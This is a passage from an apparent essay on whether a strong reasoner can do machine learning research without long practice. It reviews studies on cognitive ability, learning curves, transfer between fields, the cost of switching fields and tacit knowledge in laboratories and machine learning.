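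Some researchers dispute the lower figures. *Response to speculations about concurrent validities in selection* defends correcting for range restriction in studies of existing employees. Cucina and Hayes (2023), in *Rumors of general mental ability’s demise are the next red herring*, attribute the lower figures to the supervisor ratings that most studies use to measure performance. When military researchers instead observed people carrying out their job tasks, the corrected correlations were 0.44 for a general test and 0.55 for combinations of cognitive tests chosen for the job. In a follow-up to their own study, Sackett, Zhang and colleagues had already argued that observed tests like these show what people can do when they try their hardest, not how they usually perform. Cucina and Hayes doubt this, because people who know a test is only for research may not try their hardest.

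People's best efforts seem the better measure of whether a strong reasoner can do research, which is a reason to prefer the higher figures. But unlike research, the military tasks had a correct procedure, such as the steps for repairing a radio, and an observer could tick off each step.

Range restriction also weakens one argument against ability. Ericsson and colleagues pointed out that among scientists, engineers and doctors who had finished their training, ability tests correlated only about 0.2 with success. Those people had already passed years of examinations, so ability could have a much larger effect among people in general.

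### Children who were good at mathematics

The Study of Mathematically Precocious Youth avoids some of this trouble by testing people long before they choose a career. It gave the mathematics part of the SAT, an American college entrance exam, to able children of 12 or 13 and then followed them for decades. *Ability Differences Among People Who Have Commensurate Degrees Matter for Scientific Creativity* (Park, Lubinski and Benbow, 2008) reports on 1,586 participants from the top 1% in ability, more than 25 years after the test. The higher their score as children, the more likely they were to have at least one patent or scientific publication. This held even among people with the same level of degree, so the difference was not only due to high scorers earning more doctorates.

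These results count against the suggestion by some psychologists that ability stops mattering above a certain threshold. Everyone in the sample was already far above any plausible threshold, but differences within the top 1%, where IQs run from about 137 to over 200, still predicted who would publish. *Developmental Histories Facilitating the Emergence of Creative Scientific Expertise* (Wai and Brown, 2021) reviewed the wider research and also found little evidence of a threshold.

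In *Tracking Exceptional Human Capital Over Two Decades*, Lubinski, Benbow and colleagues compared an even more selective group, 380 people who had scored in the top 0.01% before the age of 13, with 586 graduate students from top American programmes in mathematics, engineering and physical science. By their mid-30s, the people identified by one childhood test were about as successful as those the top programmes had chosen after a full university education.

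Neither study shows that the high scorers needed less practice. They had two decades of education and work between the test and the follow-up, and nobody measured how much they practiced. A child who does well in mathematics may enjoy it more, work at it more and get into a better university. One publication is also a low standard for success in research. The studies do establish that early ability predicts scientific work many years later, which would be surprising if practice were nearly all that mattered.

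### Does ability replace practice or speed it up?

Schmidt and Hunter concluded that abler employees do better in ordinary jobs mainly because they learn the job faster and gain more knowledge of it. Ability also affected performance directly. In jobs without supervisory duties, this direct effect was only about 20% as large as the effect through knowledge, and in supervisory jobs it was 50% as large. Research might depend more on the direct effect, because researchers often face problems that nobody has solved.

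Experience also improved performance mainly by adding to people's knowledge of the job. In mid-level jobs, performance rose steadily for about five years and then levelled off. If a job takes five years to learn, someone who learns twice as fast would still need perhaps two and a half years to become fully competent.

It is less clear whether ability still matters once people have experience. Ericsson and colleagues cite a review in which ability tests predicted performance less well as people gained experience, but Schmidt and Hunter say ability keeps predicting performance indefinitely.

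In *Deliberate Practice Is Necessary but Not Sufficient to Explain Individual Differences in Piano Sight-Reading Skill* (2010), David Hambrick and Elizabeth Meinz tested 57 pianists on playing unfamiliar music from the page. The pianists' lifetime practice ranged from 260 to more than 31,000 hours and accounted for about 45% of the variance in their performance. Working memory capacity, the ability to keep information in mind while using it, accounted for another 7%, and the researchers found no sign that it mattered less to pianists who had practised more.

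Practice mattered far more than working memory in sight-reading, but players with better working memory still had an advantage even after thousands of hours of practice. Sight-reading is a fairer comparison with research than playing a rehearsed concerto, because the player has to cope with something new.

### Learning curves

How long practice takes also depends on how quickly each attempt pays off. The traditional answer is the power law of practice, which *Deep knowledge tracing with learning curves* gives as

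*Y* = *aX*^(−*b*)

where *Y* is the error rate or the time a task takes, *X* is the amount of practice, *a* is the difficulty of the task and *b* is the rate of learning.

Suppose a newcomer takes 100 minutes to find out why a training run failed, and *b* is 0.32. If the first failure is *X* = 1, each doubling of practice multiplies the time by 2^(−0.32), or about 0.8. The second failure takes 80 minutes to diagnose, the fourth 64, the eighth 51 and the sixteenth 41. The thousandth takes about 11 minutes, and practice on another thousand would reduce that by only about two minutes.

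The main alternative is an exponential curve, in which each attempt, rather than each doubling of attempts, cuts the time by the same fraction. If the second failure again takes 80 minutes, the third takes 64, the fourth takes 51 and the sixteenth takes less than 4. Real learners reach some minimum time, so researchers usually add a floor to the curve.

*Cognitive and skill acquisition trajectories in school-based music education* cites work by Heathcote, Brown and Mewhort showing that exponential curves usually fit individual learners better than power laws do. A power law can appear when researchers average many people together, because fast learners make the average improve quickly at first and slow learners keep it improving long after the fast ones have levelled off. The paper's own data, from music lessons in Chinese schools, are averaged in this way. Pupils were right 65.6% of the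 time on their first practice of a given pitch, 70.4% on their fifth and 72.7% on their thirtieth, so the last 25 attempts added about half as much as the four before them.

On either curve the largest gains come early, which helps newcomers. An expert who has debugged training runs for ten years may be only slightly faster than someone who has done it for three. But both curves describe repeated practice of one skill, and a researcher needs many skills, some of which come up too rarely for anyone to improve much through practice.

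If abler people learn faster, their curves should be steeper. Kenneth Koedinger and colleagues (2023) tested this in *An astonishing regularity in student learning rate*, using 1.3 million observations from online practice in mathematics, science and language courses. Students in the lower half began at about 55% correct on a skill and those in the upper half at about 75%, even though all of them had access to lectures or reading beforehand. Yet they improved at remarkably similar rates, typically by 0.1 in log odds per attempt, or about 2.5 percentage points. (Log odds are the logarithm of the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong.)

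*Mathematics Matters or Maybe Not* examined more than 612,000 interactions with online course material by chemistry students at American two-year colleges. The students varied widely in what they knew at the start, but how fast they learned hardly depended on their preparation in mathematics, even on the most mathematical topics.

Students who learn at similar rates can still need very different amounts of practice. If students improve by 0.1 in log odds per attempt, one who starts at 55% needs about twelve attempts to reach 80%, while one who starts at 75% needs about three. Students who start ahead may have learned more from the same lectures or from earlier courses, and reasoning ability could have helped them do so. Neither study measured intelligence, so neither directly contradicts Schmidt and Hunter.

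The courses also spared students much of the thinking by dividing the subject into small skills, choosing the exercises and giving help after mistakes. Good teaching of this sort seems to narrow the gap between students. Ericsson and colleagues describe experiments in which earlier achievement accounted for about 36% of the variance in results in ordinary classes but only 6% when each student had a tutor. A new researcher has to work out what to learn and which mistakes matter, often without a tutor, so reasoning ability should make more difference in research than in an online chemistry course.

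### Practice in a field that keeps changing

Ericsson and colleagues argued that reaching the highest level takes at least ten years in almost any field. Chess grandmasters typically needed a decade of intense preparation. On average, the most important scientists of the nineteenth century published their first work at 25 and their greatest at 35. But these figures describe people at the top of their fields, and a person can do useful research without reaching that level.

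Machine learning is too young for the ten-year rule to apply in any simple way. The transformer, the model design behind today's language models, dates from 2017, so nobody has yet had ten years' practice with it. The people who have done excellent research on transformers either learned in less than ten years or brought a good deal of skill from earlier kinds of model.

Some of what a machine learning researcher has practised becomes useless when the field drops a method, whereas a violinist's practice keeps its value because the concertos stay the same. This reduces the lead of people who have been in the field longest. Better training can also reduce that lead. Two leading violinists of Tchaikovsky's day refused to play his violin concerto because they thought it unplayable, and it is now part of the standard repertoire. Guides such as Hugging Face's may likewise let newcomers reach in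 months a level that took the first people in the field years.

Step 5 is therefore probably right that good researchers need practice, but the evidence that they need a long period of it is weak, and a strong reasoner can probably shorten that period. We can only guess by how much, because none of these studies measured research in a young engineering field that changes as quickly as machine learning. The violinists were learning an established repertoire, the employees mostly had jobs with known procedures, and the online students were answering questions with known answers. The study of precocious children did count patents and publications, but not the practice behind them. A direct test would give newcomers with different reasoning scores the same documents and GPUs, and record how many months and GPU-hours each needed before their decisions were as good as an experienced researcher's.

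## Whether problem-solving skill carries over to a new field

Step 4 of the insufficiency argument is that the knowledge needed for good machine learning research doesn't carry over from skill in other fields. Yet almost everyone who enters machine learning research brings some experience from earlier work. A physicist who switches at 35, for example, may have spent fifteen years building models, analysing data and finding out why experiments went wrong. If that practice counts in machine learning, the physicist has already done part of what step 5 requires.

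Transfer is psychologists' term for using a learned skill on new problems. Near transfer means using it on problems much like those practised, and far transfer means using it on quite different ones.

### Identical elements

Nineteenth-century schools taught Latin and geometry partly in the belief that they strengthened the mind in general. Edward Thorndike and Robert Woodworth tested a version of this belief in 1901 by having people practise estimating the areas of rectangles. People got better at estimating rectangles of the sizes they had practised on, but the practice helped much less with larger areas or other shapes. Thorndike and Woodworth concluded that practice on one task helps with another only as far as the two have elements in common. For example, Sala, Aksayli and colleagues (2019) write in *Near and Far Transfer in Cognitive Training* that analytic geometry should help a student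 with calculus, because the two overlap, while Latin sentence structure should not.

The definition of an element was never very clear. In 1989 Mark Singley and John Anderson proposed that a skill is a large set of rules, each specifying what to do to pursue a certain goal in a certain situation. On their account, how much two tasks have in common depends on how many of these rules they share.

Experimenters use many such rules. One is to hold a variable constant if it has nothing to do with the hypothesis. That rule isn't specific to any subject, so a chemist who knows it should be able to use it in machine learning. Another is to try a lower learning rate if the loss suddenly rises, which doesn't apply to chemistry. If Singley and Anderson are right, step 4 should be false for rules like holding variables constant and true for rules like lowering the learning rate.

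Applying even a general rule can require specialist knowledge. Schunn and Anderson (1999), in *The Generality/Specificity of Expertise in Scientific Reasoning*, mention the rule that scientists should investigate surprising results, but only someone who already has expectations can be surprised. SmolLM3's low scores surprised Hugging Face's team because they knew how its predecessor had scored. A newcomer might have seen nothing wrong and carried on.

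### The tumour and the fortress

A person can also know the right idea and not think of using it. Gick and Holyoak (1980), in *Analogical Problem Solving*, asked students how a doctor could destroy a stomach tumour that surgeons cannot remove. Strong rays would destroy the tumour but also the healthy tissue in their path, and weak rays would harm neither. One good answer is to aim several weak rays from different directions so that they meet at the tumour, where their effects add up.

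Some students first read a story about a general who wants to capture a fortress at the centre of a country. Mines on every road to the fortress would explode under a large force, but small groups can pass safely. The general splits the army into small groups and sends one down each road so that they all arrive at once.

Without the fortress story, 8% of students thought of converging rays. Among those who read it and were told it might help, 76% did, counting partial answers. In a later experiment, students memorised the fortress story and two irrelevant ones, supposedly as a memory test, before seeing the medical problem. When the experimenters hinted that one of the stories might help, 11 of 12 students found the answer. Without the hint, only 3 of 15 did, and two of those three said they hadn't thought of using the stories. Even when students had memorised only the fortress story, just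 41% found the answer without a hint, and a hint raised the total to 76%.

So most students could apply the idea, but many did not notice that it applied. Catrambone and Holyoak (1989) report a similar pattern across several studies. Beginners often borrow from earlier examples in the same subject, but much less often when the problems come from different fields and look different.

People can also carry over an idea that doesn't work for the new problem. In another of Gick and Holyoak's experiments, students first had to solve the general's problem themselves. Twenty-four of them proposed sending small groups one after another down a single road, and 10 of those later suggested spreading the ray treatment over time, which doesn't spare the healthy tissue. Only 3 of the other 21 students suggested this treatment.

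A mathematician new to machine learning will probably miss useful connections in the same way. But colleagues and papers can supply the hint, and in these experiments a very vague hint was enough. The students had learned the fortress story only minutes earlier, and an idea that a physicist has used for ten years on many different problems should come to mind more easily.

### How far machine learning is from mathematics

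"Far" can mean several things. Barnett and Ceci (2002), in *When and where do we apply what we learn?*, list nine dimensions on which the old task and the new one can differ, three concerning the skill and six concerning the setting. A mathematician's move to machine learning might look roughly like this:

| Dimension | From mathematics to machine learning |
|---|---|
| Skill learned | A particular proof technique rarely applies, but trying the simplest case first often does |
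| Change in performance | A good approach may carry over before speed or accuracy does |
| Memory demands | Nobody says which piece of mathematics is relevant, so the newcomer has to think of it unprompted |
| Knowledge domain | Both fields use linear algebra, calculus and probability, but few mathematicians deal with noisy measurements |
| Physical setting | Both are desk work, though one also needs a cluster of GPUs |
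| Time | Years may pass between learning a technique and needing it |
| Purpose | A proof has to be correct, while a training method has to work well enough |
| Social setting | Many mathematicians work alone or in small groups, while large models need teams |
| Form | Mathematicians read and write proofs, while machine learning researchers mostly work with code, logs and plots |

Physics and machine learning are fairly similar in the knowledge they require and in their physical setting, but they differ greatly in purpose and in their demands on memory. The difference would be smaller for an experimental physicist, who is used to noisy data. Barnett and Ceci argue that, with this many dimensions, a single figure for the size of far transfer makes little sense. A failure to transfer skill from chess to school mathematics is therefore weak evidence about whether skill transfers from physics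 to machine learning.

### Training the mind in general

Most recent evidence on far transfer is about activities meant to improve people's thinking in general. Sala and Gobet (2017) combined the results of studies in which children aged 3 to 16 trained their working memory. The trained children gained 0.46 standard deviations more than other children on tasks similar to the training, but only 0.12 more on more distant skills such as reasoning and mathematics. Better-designed studies found smaller effects.

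The choice of comparison group matters. Children who join a chess programme may try harder on later tests because they expect to have improved, while children who continue with ordinary lessons have no such expectation. An active control group does another new activity, such as a different board game, so that both groups expect to improve.

Sala, Aksayli and colleagues combined meta-analyses on working-memory training, chess, music lessons, video games and games that involve exercise. Far transfer, meaning improvement on tasks unlike those trained, looked small or absent in the raw results. After they allowed for placebo effects and for journals' preference for positive findings, it was zero for every programme and age group. The result for music is still disputed. *Near and far transfer*, a reanalysis of Sala and Gobet's later study of music lessons, found a significant benefit after correcting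 what it describes as inconsistent treatment of the near-transfer results.

These findings make it unlikely that years of physics raise a person's general reasoning ability. But an able outsider already has that ability. Sala and colleagues say that people who excel in several fields do so because their general ability helps them learn each field faster. A brilliant physicist could then do well in machine learning even if nothing learned in physics were useful there. Step 4 would still be true, but it would not keep the physicist from doing good work in the field for long.

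People can also learn particular rules of reasoning that apply in many fields. In a study published in 1988, Darrin Lehman, Richard Lempert and Richard Nisbett tested graduate students at the start of their courses and again two years later. The test included everyday problems that called for statistical or methodological reasoning, such as noticing that a group was too small to support a conclusion. Psychology students' scores rose by about 70% and medical students' by about 25%, while law and chemistry students hardly improved. The researchers' explanation was that psychologists and doctors constantly have to draw conclusions from uncertain evidence, while chemists can usually avoid this by controlling their experiments tightly. The students weren't randomly assigned to subjects, so psychology may have attracted people who were ready to learn this kind of reasoning. If the researchers'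 explanation is right, a psychologist may be better prepared than a chemist for machine learning, where two identical training runs can end with different losses.

Zhe Chen and David Klahr taught schoolchildren aged about seven to ten to change one variable at a time, as machine learning researchers do in an ablation. To find out whether a steeper ramp makes a ball roll further, for example, a child has to use the same ball and the same surface in both trials. After explicit teaching with one apparatus, the children designed better tests with others. Seven months later, the oldest children still did better than untaught classmates on written problems about different subjects.

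Researchers disagree about how common transfer is. *Efficiency and Innovation in Transfer* cites some who find hardly any evidence of it and others who consider it ubiquitous. Part of the disagreement is about what to measure. In 1999 John Bransford and Daniel Schwartz described fifth-graders and college students who tried to write a plan to save bald eagles from extinction, and neither group wrote good plans. But when they listed what they would need to find out, the younger children asked about individual eagles, such as what they eat, while the college students asked about the ecosystems that eagles need. Education had prepared the college students to learn about eagles, but a test of their first plans could not detect this. A physicist's first month of work in machine learning may similarly fail to show how well prepared they are to learn the field.

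### Psychologists outside their speciality

Schunn and Anderson tested transfer by giving one research problem to four professors who studied memory, six professors of social or developmental psychology, and 30 undergraduates who had never taken a course in research methods. The two groups of professors had similar experience and had published an average of about 40 journal articles per person, but the memory specialists averaged 20 publications on memory and the other professors 1.5.

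The problem was to explain why people remember things better when they space out their study sessions. One theory was that memories become attached to the surroundings and mood in which people form them, so spaced study attaches them to a wider range of situations. The other was that people forget things more slowly if those things have tended to come up at long intervals. Participants had up to 40 minutes to design experiments on a computer that simulated the results. They could vary six things, including the gap between study sessions, the delay before the test and the kind of test.

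Both groups of professors had the general skills of experimental design. All ten mentioned the theories while designing their first experiment. They chose sensible values for their variables, such as repetition counts far enough apart to make a difference. They never broke the researchers' three rules for choosing values, while undergraduates often did. About half the undergraduates tried to vary more than four things at once, but none of the non-specialist professors did. The professors were also better at detecting when one variable changed the effect of another, and rarely mistook noise for such an effect. Even after running experiments, more than a third of the undergraduates justified a conclusion about at least one theory only with their own opinions.

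Only the memory researchers had the specialist skills. They were more likely to vary the kind of memory test, because they knew that many findings depend on it. One of the theories made it important to keep the gaps between study sessions in the same range as the delay before the test, and the memory researchers always did this, while other participants often didn't. All four memory researchers worked out that the first theory was wrong. Far fewer of the other participants did, even among the other professors, so good general technique often wasn't enough to get the right answer.

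The study also compared undergraduates with high and moderate SAT mathematics scores, averaging 728 and 586. Across all the general skills, the high scorers did only slightly better, and the difference could easily have been due to chance. The two groups differed greatly on one skill, though. While designing experiments, 64% of the high scorers mentioned the theories at some point, compared with 6% of the others. Mathematical ability seems to have helped students understand what the task was, but it did not replace research experience, at least not within 40 minutes.

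These results are uncertain because the study included so few professors. Schunn and Anderson reported some differences that would arise by chance up to one time in five, a looser standard than usual. They also chose a problem that needed no jargon, and the computer listed the variables, so the outsiders did not have to think of them. And social psychology is close to the psychology of memory, although they point out that the two fields have different theories, journals and conferences.

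Two older studies suggest that less problem-solving skill carries over when the new field is further from a person's own. Jan Maarten Schraagen asked psychologists to design a study of what people taste when they drink Coca-Cola. Psychologists from other specialities were as systematic as experts on the senses, but their designs were much worse. They were logical but often would not have worked in practice. James Voss and colleagues asked how to raise crop production in the Soviet Union. Political scientists who studied other regions spent a long time working out what the problem was, as the Soviet specialists did. Chemists proposed many concrete solutions straight away and did no better than undergraduates.

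King (2011) summarises a study that found a smaller difference in method between novices and experts. Students with little knowledge of a subject formed hypotheses and ran experiments much as more expert groups did, but their lack of knowledge made it harder for them to develop and test models. The studies differ on how far novices fall short in method, but specialists had an advantage in all of them.

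An experimental physicist new to machine learning would presumably know to change one thing at a time and to repeat noisy measurements, but might not know which learning rates to try, or that the best one can depend on how much text the model processes in each training step. Small language models often score no better than chance on hard benchmarks, so a newcomer could easily run an experiment in which every version gets the same useless score. A colleague could explain each of these things in a minute, but the newcomer would have to know to ask.

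### The cost of changing field

Publication records allow rough comparisons of far more researchers. Hill, Yin and colleagues, in *The Pivot Penalty in Research* (2025), analysed 37 million papers published between 1970 and 2020. They calculated each paper's pivot size by comparing the journals it cited with those its author had cited in the previous three years. A pivot size of 0 means the mix of journals was the same, and 1 means there was no overlap. A paper counted as a hit if it was among the 5% most cited in its field and year.

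Papers with larger pivots were less likely to be hits in more than 90% of fields. Moving into a new broad field typically raised the pivot size from about 0.5 to 0.7, which was associated with a drop of about two percentage points in the chance of a hit, or roughly 40% of the 5% average.

Researchers who change direction may differ from those who don't. Hill and colleagues partly accounted for this by comparing each author's papers with one another. Among papers from 2005 to 2010 by authors who had published repeatedly in the same journal, a complete pivot lowered the chance of a hit by 7.5 percentage points compared with no pivot. The penalty was still 4.1 points when they compared authors only with themselves, so differences between people accounted for nearly half of it in that sample.

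They also used retractions as a natural experiment. When a journal withdraws a paper, scientists who relied on it have a reason to move to other topics, whatever their ability. Scientists who had cited a retracted paper more than once pivoted more afterwards, and their chance of a hit fell by 0.7 percentage points relative to similar scientists. This is better evidence that pivoting itself does harm, although the retraction could also have damaged a whole line of research, making all work on it less popular.

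Citations also depend on more than the quality of the work. A newcomer may write an equally good paper but have no reputation or contacts in the field, so fewer people read it. *Evaluation 1 of "Adaptability and the Pivot Penalty in Science and Technology"* (2025), a review published by The Unjournal, raises further doubts, including about the timing of rewards and changes in what journals prefer.

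The measure works especially badly for computer science, where researchers publish mainly at conferences. The database treats each year's conference proceedings as a new journal, so a researcher who has not changed topic can appear to have made a large pivot. Three small computing fields were among the few in which larger pivots were associated with more hits, though the larger computing fields showed the usual penalty. The comparison covers only the previous three years, so the penalty applies to recent arrivals and not, for example, to a physicist who has worked in machine learning for five years.

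*The Costs of Early-career Disciplinary Pivots* (Xiang, David and colleagues, 2026) studied people who had several years to adapt to a new field. It covered 171,347 applications for doctoral places at one American university, 38.5% of them from people whose earlier degree was in another subject. Among the students who enrolled, those who had made an average-sized switch were finishing at a rate 10.7% lower at any given time than similar students who had stayed in their subject, though anything from about 1% to 19% would fit the data. Students who had switched published about as much as the others and were cited about as often. They were also no more likely to be among the most productive or most cited students, which does not support the idea that outsiders bring a rare but large advantage.

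The university was slightly less likely to admit applicants from other subjects even when their grades were equally good, so those who got in may have had strengths that the data did not record. Many also switched between closely related subjects, for instance from electrical engineering to computer science. Still, the result suggests that able people can change subject early in a career and reach a similar standard, though it takes them some extra time. This is encouraging for the third reading of "enough", in which the reasoner may learn the rest with an acceptable amount of time and effort.

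### Physicists and mathematicians who switched

Some well-known machine learning researchers trained in other fields. Jared Kaplan and Sam McCandlish, both trained in theoretical physics, led the work behind *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), which showed that a model's loss falls along a simple curve as parameters, data and computation increase. The paper strongly influenced how laboratories planned their models. Jascha Sohl-Dickstein, who had a doctorate in biophysics, drew on the physics of diffusion to propose the method that many image generators now use. Greg Yang, who trained as a mathematician, worked out in theory how to choose a learning rate on a small model that would still suit a much wider one, then confirmed the result in experiments with colleagues.

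In each case something useful carried over. Physicists are used to looking for simple laws that hold across many scales, and the work on scaling looked for laws of this kind. But Kaplan and McCandlish had experienced machine learning researchers as co-authors, and Sohl-Dickstein had worked on machine learning for years before the diffusion paper. A newcomer who matched experienced researchers from the start would refute step 4, but none of them is known to have done so.

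The scaling study also got a detail wrong. In 2022, researchers at DeepMind found that following its advice produced models too big for the amount of text they were trained on. They partly blamed its use of one learning rate schedule for runs of different lengths. Later researchers blamed other details, including how long the learning rate took to warm up. The study's experienced co-authors missed the problem too, so it would be unfair to call it a beginner's mistake.

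Success stories leave out the people who tried and failed. Suppose that 1,000 physicists go into machine learning research and 50 become leading figures, while 40 of 200 people with doctorates in machine learning do. The field would then have more leading figures from physics than from machine learning, even though the specialists were four times as likely to succeed. Laboratories also probably hired physicists who were exceptional even among physicists. To estimate how much a background in physics helps or hurts, you would need to know how many people of similar ability started from each background, how much help they had, and how they were doing after the same number of years.

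Step 4 is too strong as a flat statement. Habits of careful experimentation seem to carry over, at least between fields that experiment in similar ways, and shared mathematics should too. Outsiders mostly lack specific knowledge, such as which settings interact and which results should look suspicious. If experienced researchers have written down most of this knowledge, a physicist can learn it by reading, and the lack of transfer is a fairly small obstacle.

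## Tacit knowledge in laboratories and in machine learning

Step 3 of the insufficiency argument is that newcomers cannot get all the knowledge they need from documents. Tacit knowledge is knowledge that guides skilled work but is not written down. A good manual would solve the problem where nobody has taken the trouble to write the knowledge down, but not where the knowledge is hard to put into words.

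### Knowing more than we can tell

Michael Polanyi, a chemist who became a philosopher, wrote in 1966 that "we can know more than we can tell." We can pick out a familiar face among thousands, for example, but usually can't explain how. Polanyi also pointed out that cyclists stay upright by steering in the direction they are falling. Few cyclists could state this rule, and a beginner who has memorised it will still fall off.

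Harry Collins, a sociologist of science, divided tacit knowledge into three kinds in a 2010 book. Relational tacit knowledge is knowledge that people could state but don't. They may want to keep it secret, assume that everyone knows it, or not realise that it matters. Somatic tacit knowledge depends on the human body and brain. An engineer can write down equations for balancing a bicycle and build a robot that follows them, but a person cannot ride by solving equations. Collective tacit knowledge belongs to a society, and people learn it by taking part in that society. Cycling in traffic requires it, because a cyclist has to know what local drivers expect. According to Taber's (2013) review of the book, Collins regards individuals as parasites on this shared knowledge.

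Many definitions don't separate these kinds. Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi, who studied nuclear weapons design, define tacit knowledge as knowledge that "has not been (and perhaps cannot be) formulated explicitly" (quoted in Physics Today's *Learning to build the bomb*). If machine learning know-how has not been formulated explicitly but could be, step 3 describes only the current state of the field's documents, and better documents could make it false.

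### The laser that nobody could build from a paper

In *The TEA Set*, Collins (1974) studied how laboratories learned to build the TEA laser, a new kind of gas laser. It worked at atmospheric pressure, where an electric discharge through gas tends to collapse into a spark. A Canadian defence laboratory, which Collins called Origin, got one working in 1968 and announced it in 1970. The device was fairly small and inexpensive, with equipment costing between £500 and £2,000. Anyone who had built the simpler version could build another in a few days.

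In 1971 Collins found seven British laboratories that had built a TEA laser or were trying to, and interviewed their staff. He later visited the North American laboratories that had helped them. Several of the people he spoke to had tried to build the laser using only written sources, sometimes including internal reports, but none had succeeded. The laboratories that succeeded had all learned from one with a working laser, through visits, phone calls or exchanges of staff. Even then, the first attempt after a visit often failed, and the builders had to go back with more questions. Two attempts to learn from someone who had all the details but had never built the laser also failed.

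Competition was part of the reason. A scientist at Origin told Collins that published articles always contained enough to show that you had done something, but never enough for others to repeat it. Some laboratories answered visitors' questions truthfully but volunteered nothing, so visitors learned only what they knew to ask about.

But the builders themselves often didn't know which details mattered. In Physics Today's *Q&A*, Collins gives the example of the wire from a large capacitor to the top electrode. Someone working from a circuit diagram would naturally put the heavy capacitor on the bench, which made the wire too long. A long wire resists sudden changes in current, so the laser wouldn't work. People who had visited a successful laboratory copied its awkward metal frame, which held the capacitor close to the electrode, so their wire was short whether or not they knew why that mattered.

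Laser builders could also be wrong about what was important. One laboratory gave others equations for the curved shape of the electrodes and the impression that the machining had to be very precise. A laboratory that tried to follow this advice could not overcome the difficulties. Meanwhile, another British laboratory had a working laser with electrodes filed roughly to shape, and an American laboratory had one that used lengths of aluminium banister rail. Collins estimated that sharing this information could have saved perhaps six months and £2,000.

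According to Taber, Collins's later book treats this sort of laboratory craft as collective knowledge. But the wire and the electrodes seem to fit the relational kind better, because once someone had worked out what mattered, they could pass it on in a sentence. The literature did improve, and by the time Collins wrote, one article included scale drawings, part numbers and instructions for making a special tool. An American group that set out to follow it first phoned its authors to check the measurements.

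Skilled people could also work out some of the tacit knowledge themselves. A British defence laboratory and a French one built the more advanced version no more than six months after Origin did. Collins acknowledged that his chosen field suited his argument, because it was experimental and so new that nobody had learned its craft as a student. Machine learning research on large models is also experimental and fairly new.

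### Whether such knowledge can be lost

Knowledge that exists only in people can disappear when they retire. In *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995) argued that if weapons design stopped and no new generation learned it from the old one, nuclear weapons would be uninvented in an important but qualified sense. A country that wanted them again would have to do something closer to inventing them than to copying them.

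Part of their evidence was that physicists had badly underestimated the work. They wrote in The Independent that Eugene Wigner, a future Nobel laureate, advised Edward Teller not to join the new laboratory at Los Alamos because he thought designing an atomic bomb would be too easy. Los Alamos eventually needed several thousand staff, many of whom worked on engineering problems that the physicists had not expected to be difficult.

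An essay on tacit knowledge on the blog Nintil describes a case in which some of the necessary knowledge was missing. Fogbank is a material used in American nuclear weapons. When the government needed more of it decades after production had ended, engineers had the original instructions and could talk to people from the original project, but making it again still took years and millions of dollars. The old process had introduced an essential impurity that nobody on the original team had known about, so neither openness nor apprenticeship could have passed on that knowledge.

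A 1960s experiment suggests why "uninvented" needs its qualification. An American weapons laboratory asked a few young physicists with no weapons experience to design a bomb from public information, and within about three years they had a credible design. They didn't have to build it, so the experiment did not test the skills that Fogbank's makers had lost. The two cases suggest that losing tacit knowledge usually means years of extra work. *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament* (Ritchie, 2023) treats the erosion of tacit knowledge as one of several ways to make disarmament harder to reverse, alongside dismantling the materials and institutions.

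### What machine learning papers leave out

Machine learning researchers can share exact copies of much of what they make, which laser builders could not do. In *RECLAIM*, Salunkhe, Ding and colleagues (2026) used an AI model to check what researchers had released with 687 papers from NeurIPS 2025, a major machine learning conference. The code was available for 77% of the papers, and the trained model for 33%.

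Code can contain important choices that the paper barely mentions. A well-known example is PPO, a popular method in reinforcement learning, where a model learns by trial and error from rewards. In *Implementation Matters in Deep Policy Gradients* (2020), Logan Engstrom and colleagues examined nine small choices in the standard PPO code, such as rescaling the rewards and gradually lowering the learning rate. They removed these choices from PPO and added them to its predecessor, TRPO, and found that they accounted for most of PPO's advantage over TRPO. That advantage had appeared to come from PPO's new way of stopping any single update from changing the model's behaviour too much.

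Someone who read only the original PPO paper would have misunderstood why the method worked, much as laser builders misunderstood the electrodes. Engstrom's team did not need to visit PPO's inventors to find out, because they had the code and could run ablations on it. Their findings, which had been relational tacit knowledge, are now published.

Code does not usually record what failed. In *The Last Human-Written Paper*, Liu, Pei and colleagues (2026) complain that researchers write up months of wrong turns as a tidy story, so other groups repeat the same mistakes. In 24,008 attempts by AI agents at RE-Bench, a set of machine learning research tasks, they found that failed attempts accounted for about 90% of the money spent. In five open-ended tasks, agents made faster progress when they had a record of earlier failures, but the record could also hold a capable agent back because the agent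 kept to similar approaches.

Some teams do publish their failures. In 2022 Meta released the logbook of OPT-175B, a language model with 175 billion parameters that it had trained on 992 GPUs. Over about two months, hardware failures forced the staff to restart training by hand at least 35 times. Several times the loss shot up, and they resumed from an earlier saved copy of the model with a lower learning rate. They also switched to a simpler optimizer in the middle of the run, but progress stalled and they switched back. A newcomer can see from the logbook what experienced people noticed, what they tried and how often they were wrong.

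Such records may also help with knowledge that is hard to state. An experienced researcher may look at a loss curve and sense that something is wrong, as a chess master sees a weak position. In Collins's terms this is probably somatic knowledge, because it depends on patterns stored in a particular brain. Nintil argues that explanations alone cannot teach such skills, but that a large library of examples with their context could speed up learning. The essay presents this as a hypothesis that nobody has properly tested. It is plausible for loss curves, because a student can see exactly what the expert saw.

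The same essay describes Collins's study of physicists who were measuring the quality of sapphire crystals. A group in Glasgow had trouble matching Russian results until it learned to grease a thread with oil from the experimenter's skin, and only some people's skin worked. After the study, Collins proposed that scientists report how hard a result was to get, for instance by writing that the first success took 17 months and about 165 attempts, and that a new sample now takes about seven attempts. If a machine learning paper included this information, readers would know whether to give up after three failed runs or keep going.

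Collective tacit knowledge is harder to record in a logbook. Researchers learn from one another which benchmarks people still trust, how much tuning makes a comparison fair, and which well-known results nobody has been able to reproduce. These standards change, and research taste may depend partly on them. A newcomer can learn some of this from published reviews and online arguments, but learns it faster from colleagues.

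Companies also withhold a great deal of knowledge that they could put into words. OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4 omitted the model's size, training data and training method, citing competition and safety. These details are relational tacit knowledge to an outsider, though employees may be able to read them in internal documents. A new employee at such a company is therefore much better placed than an equally able reader elsewhere.

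### Reproducing papers from their text

The most direct test of step 3 is to give someone a paper and see whether they can reproduce its results. In 2019, Edward Raff reported the largest early attempt by one researcher. Raff tried to reproduce 255 papers published between 1984 and 2017 without looking at the authors' code, and succeeded with 162 (64%), according to Salunkhe and colleagues.

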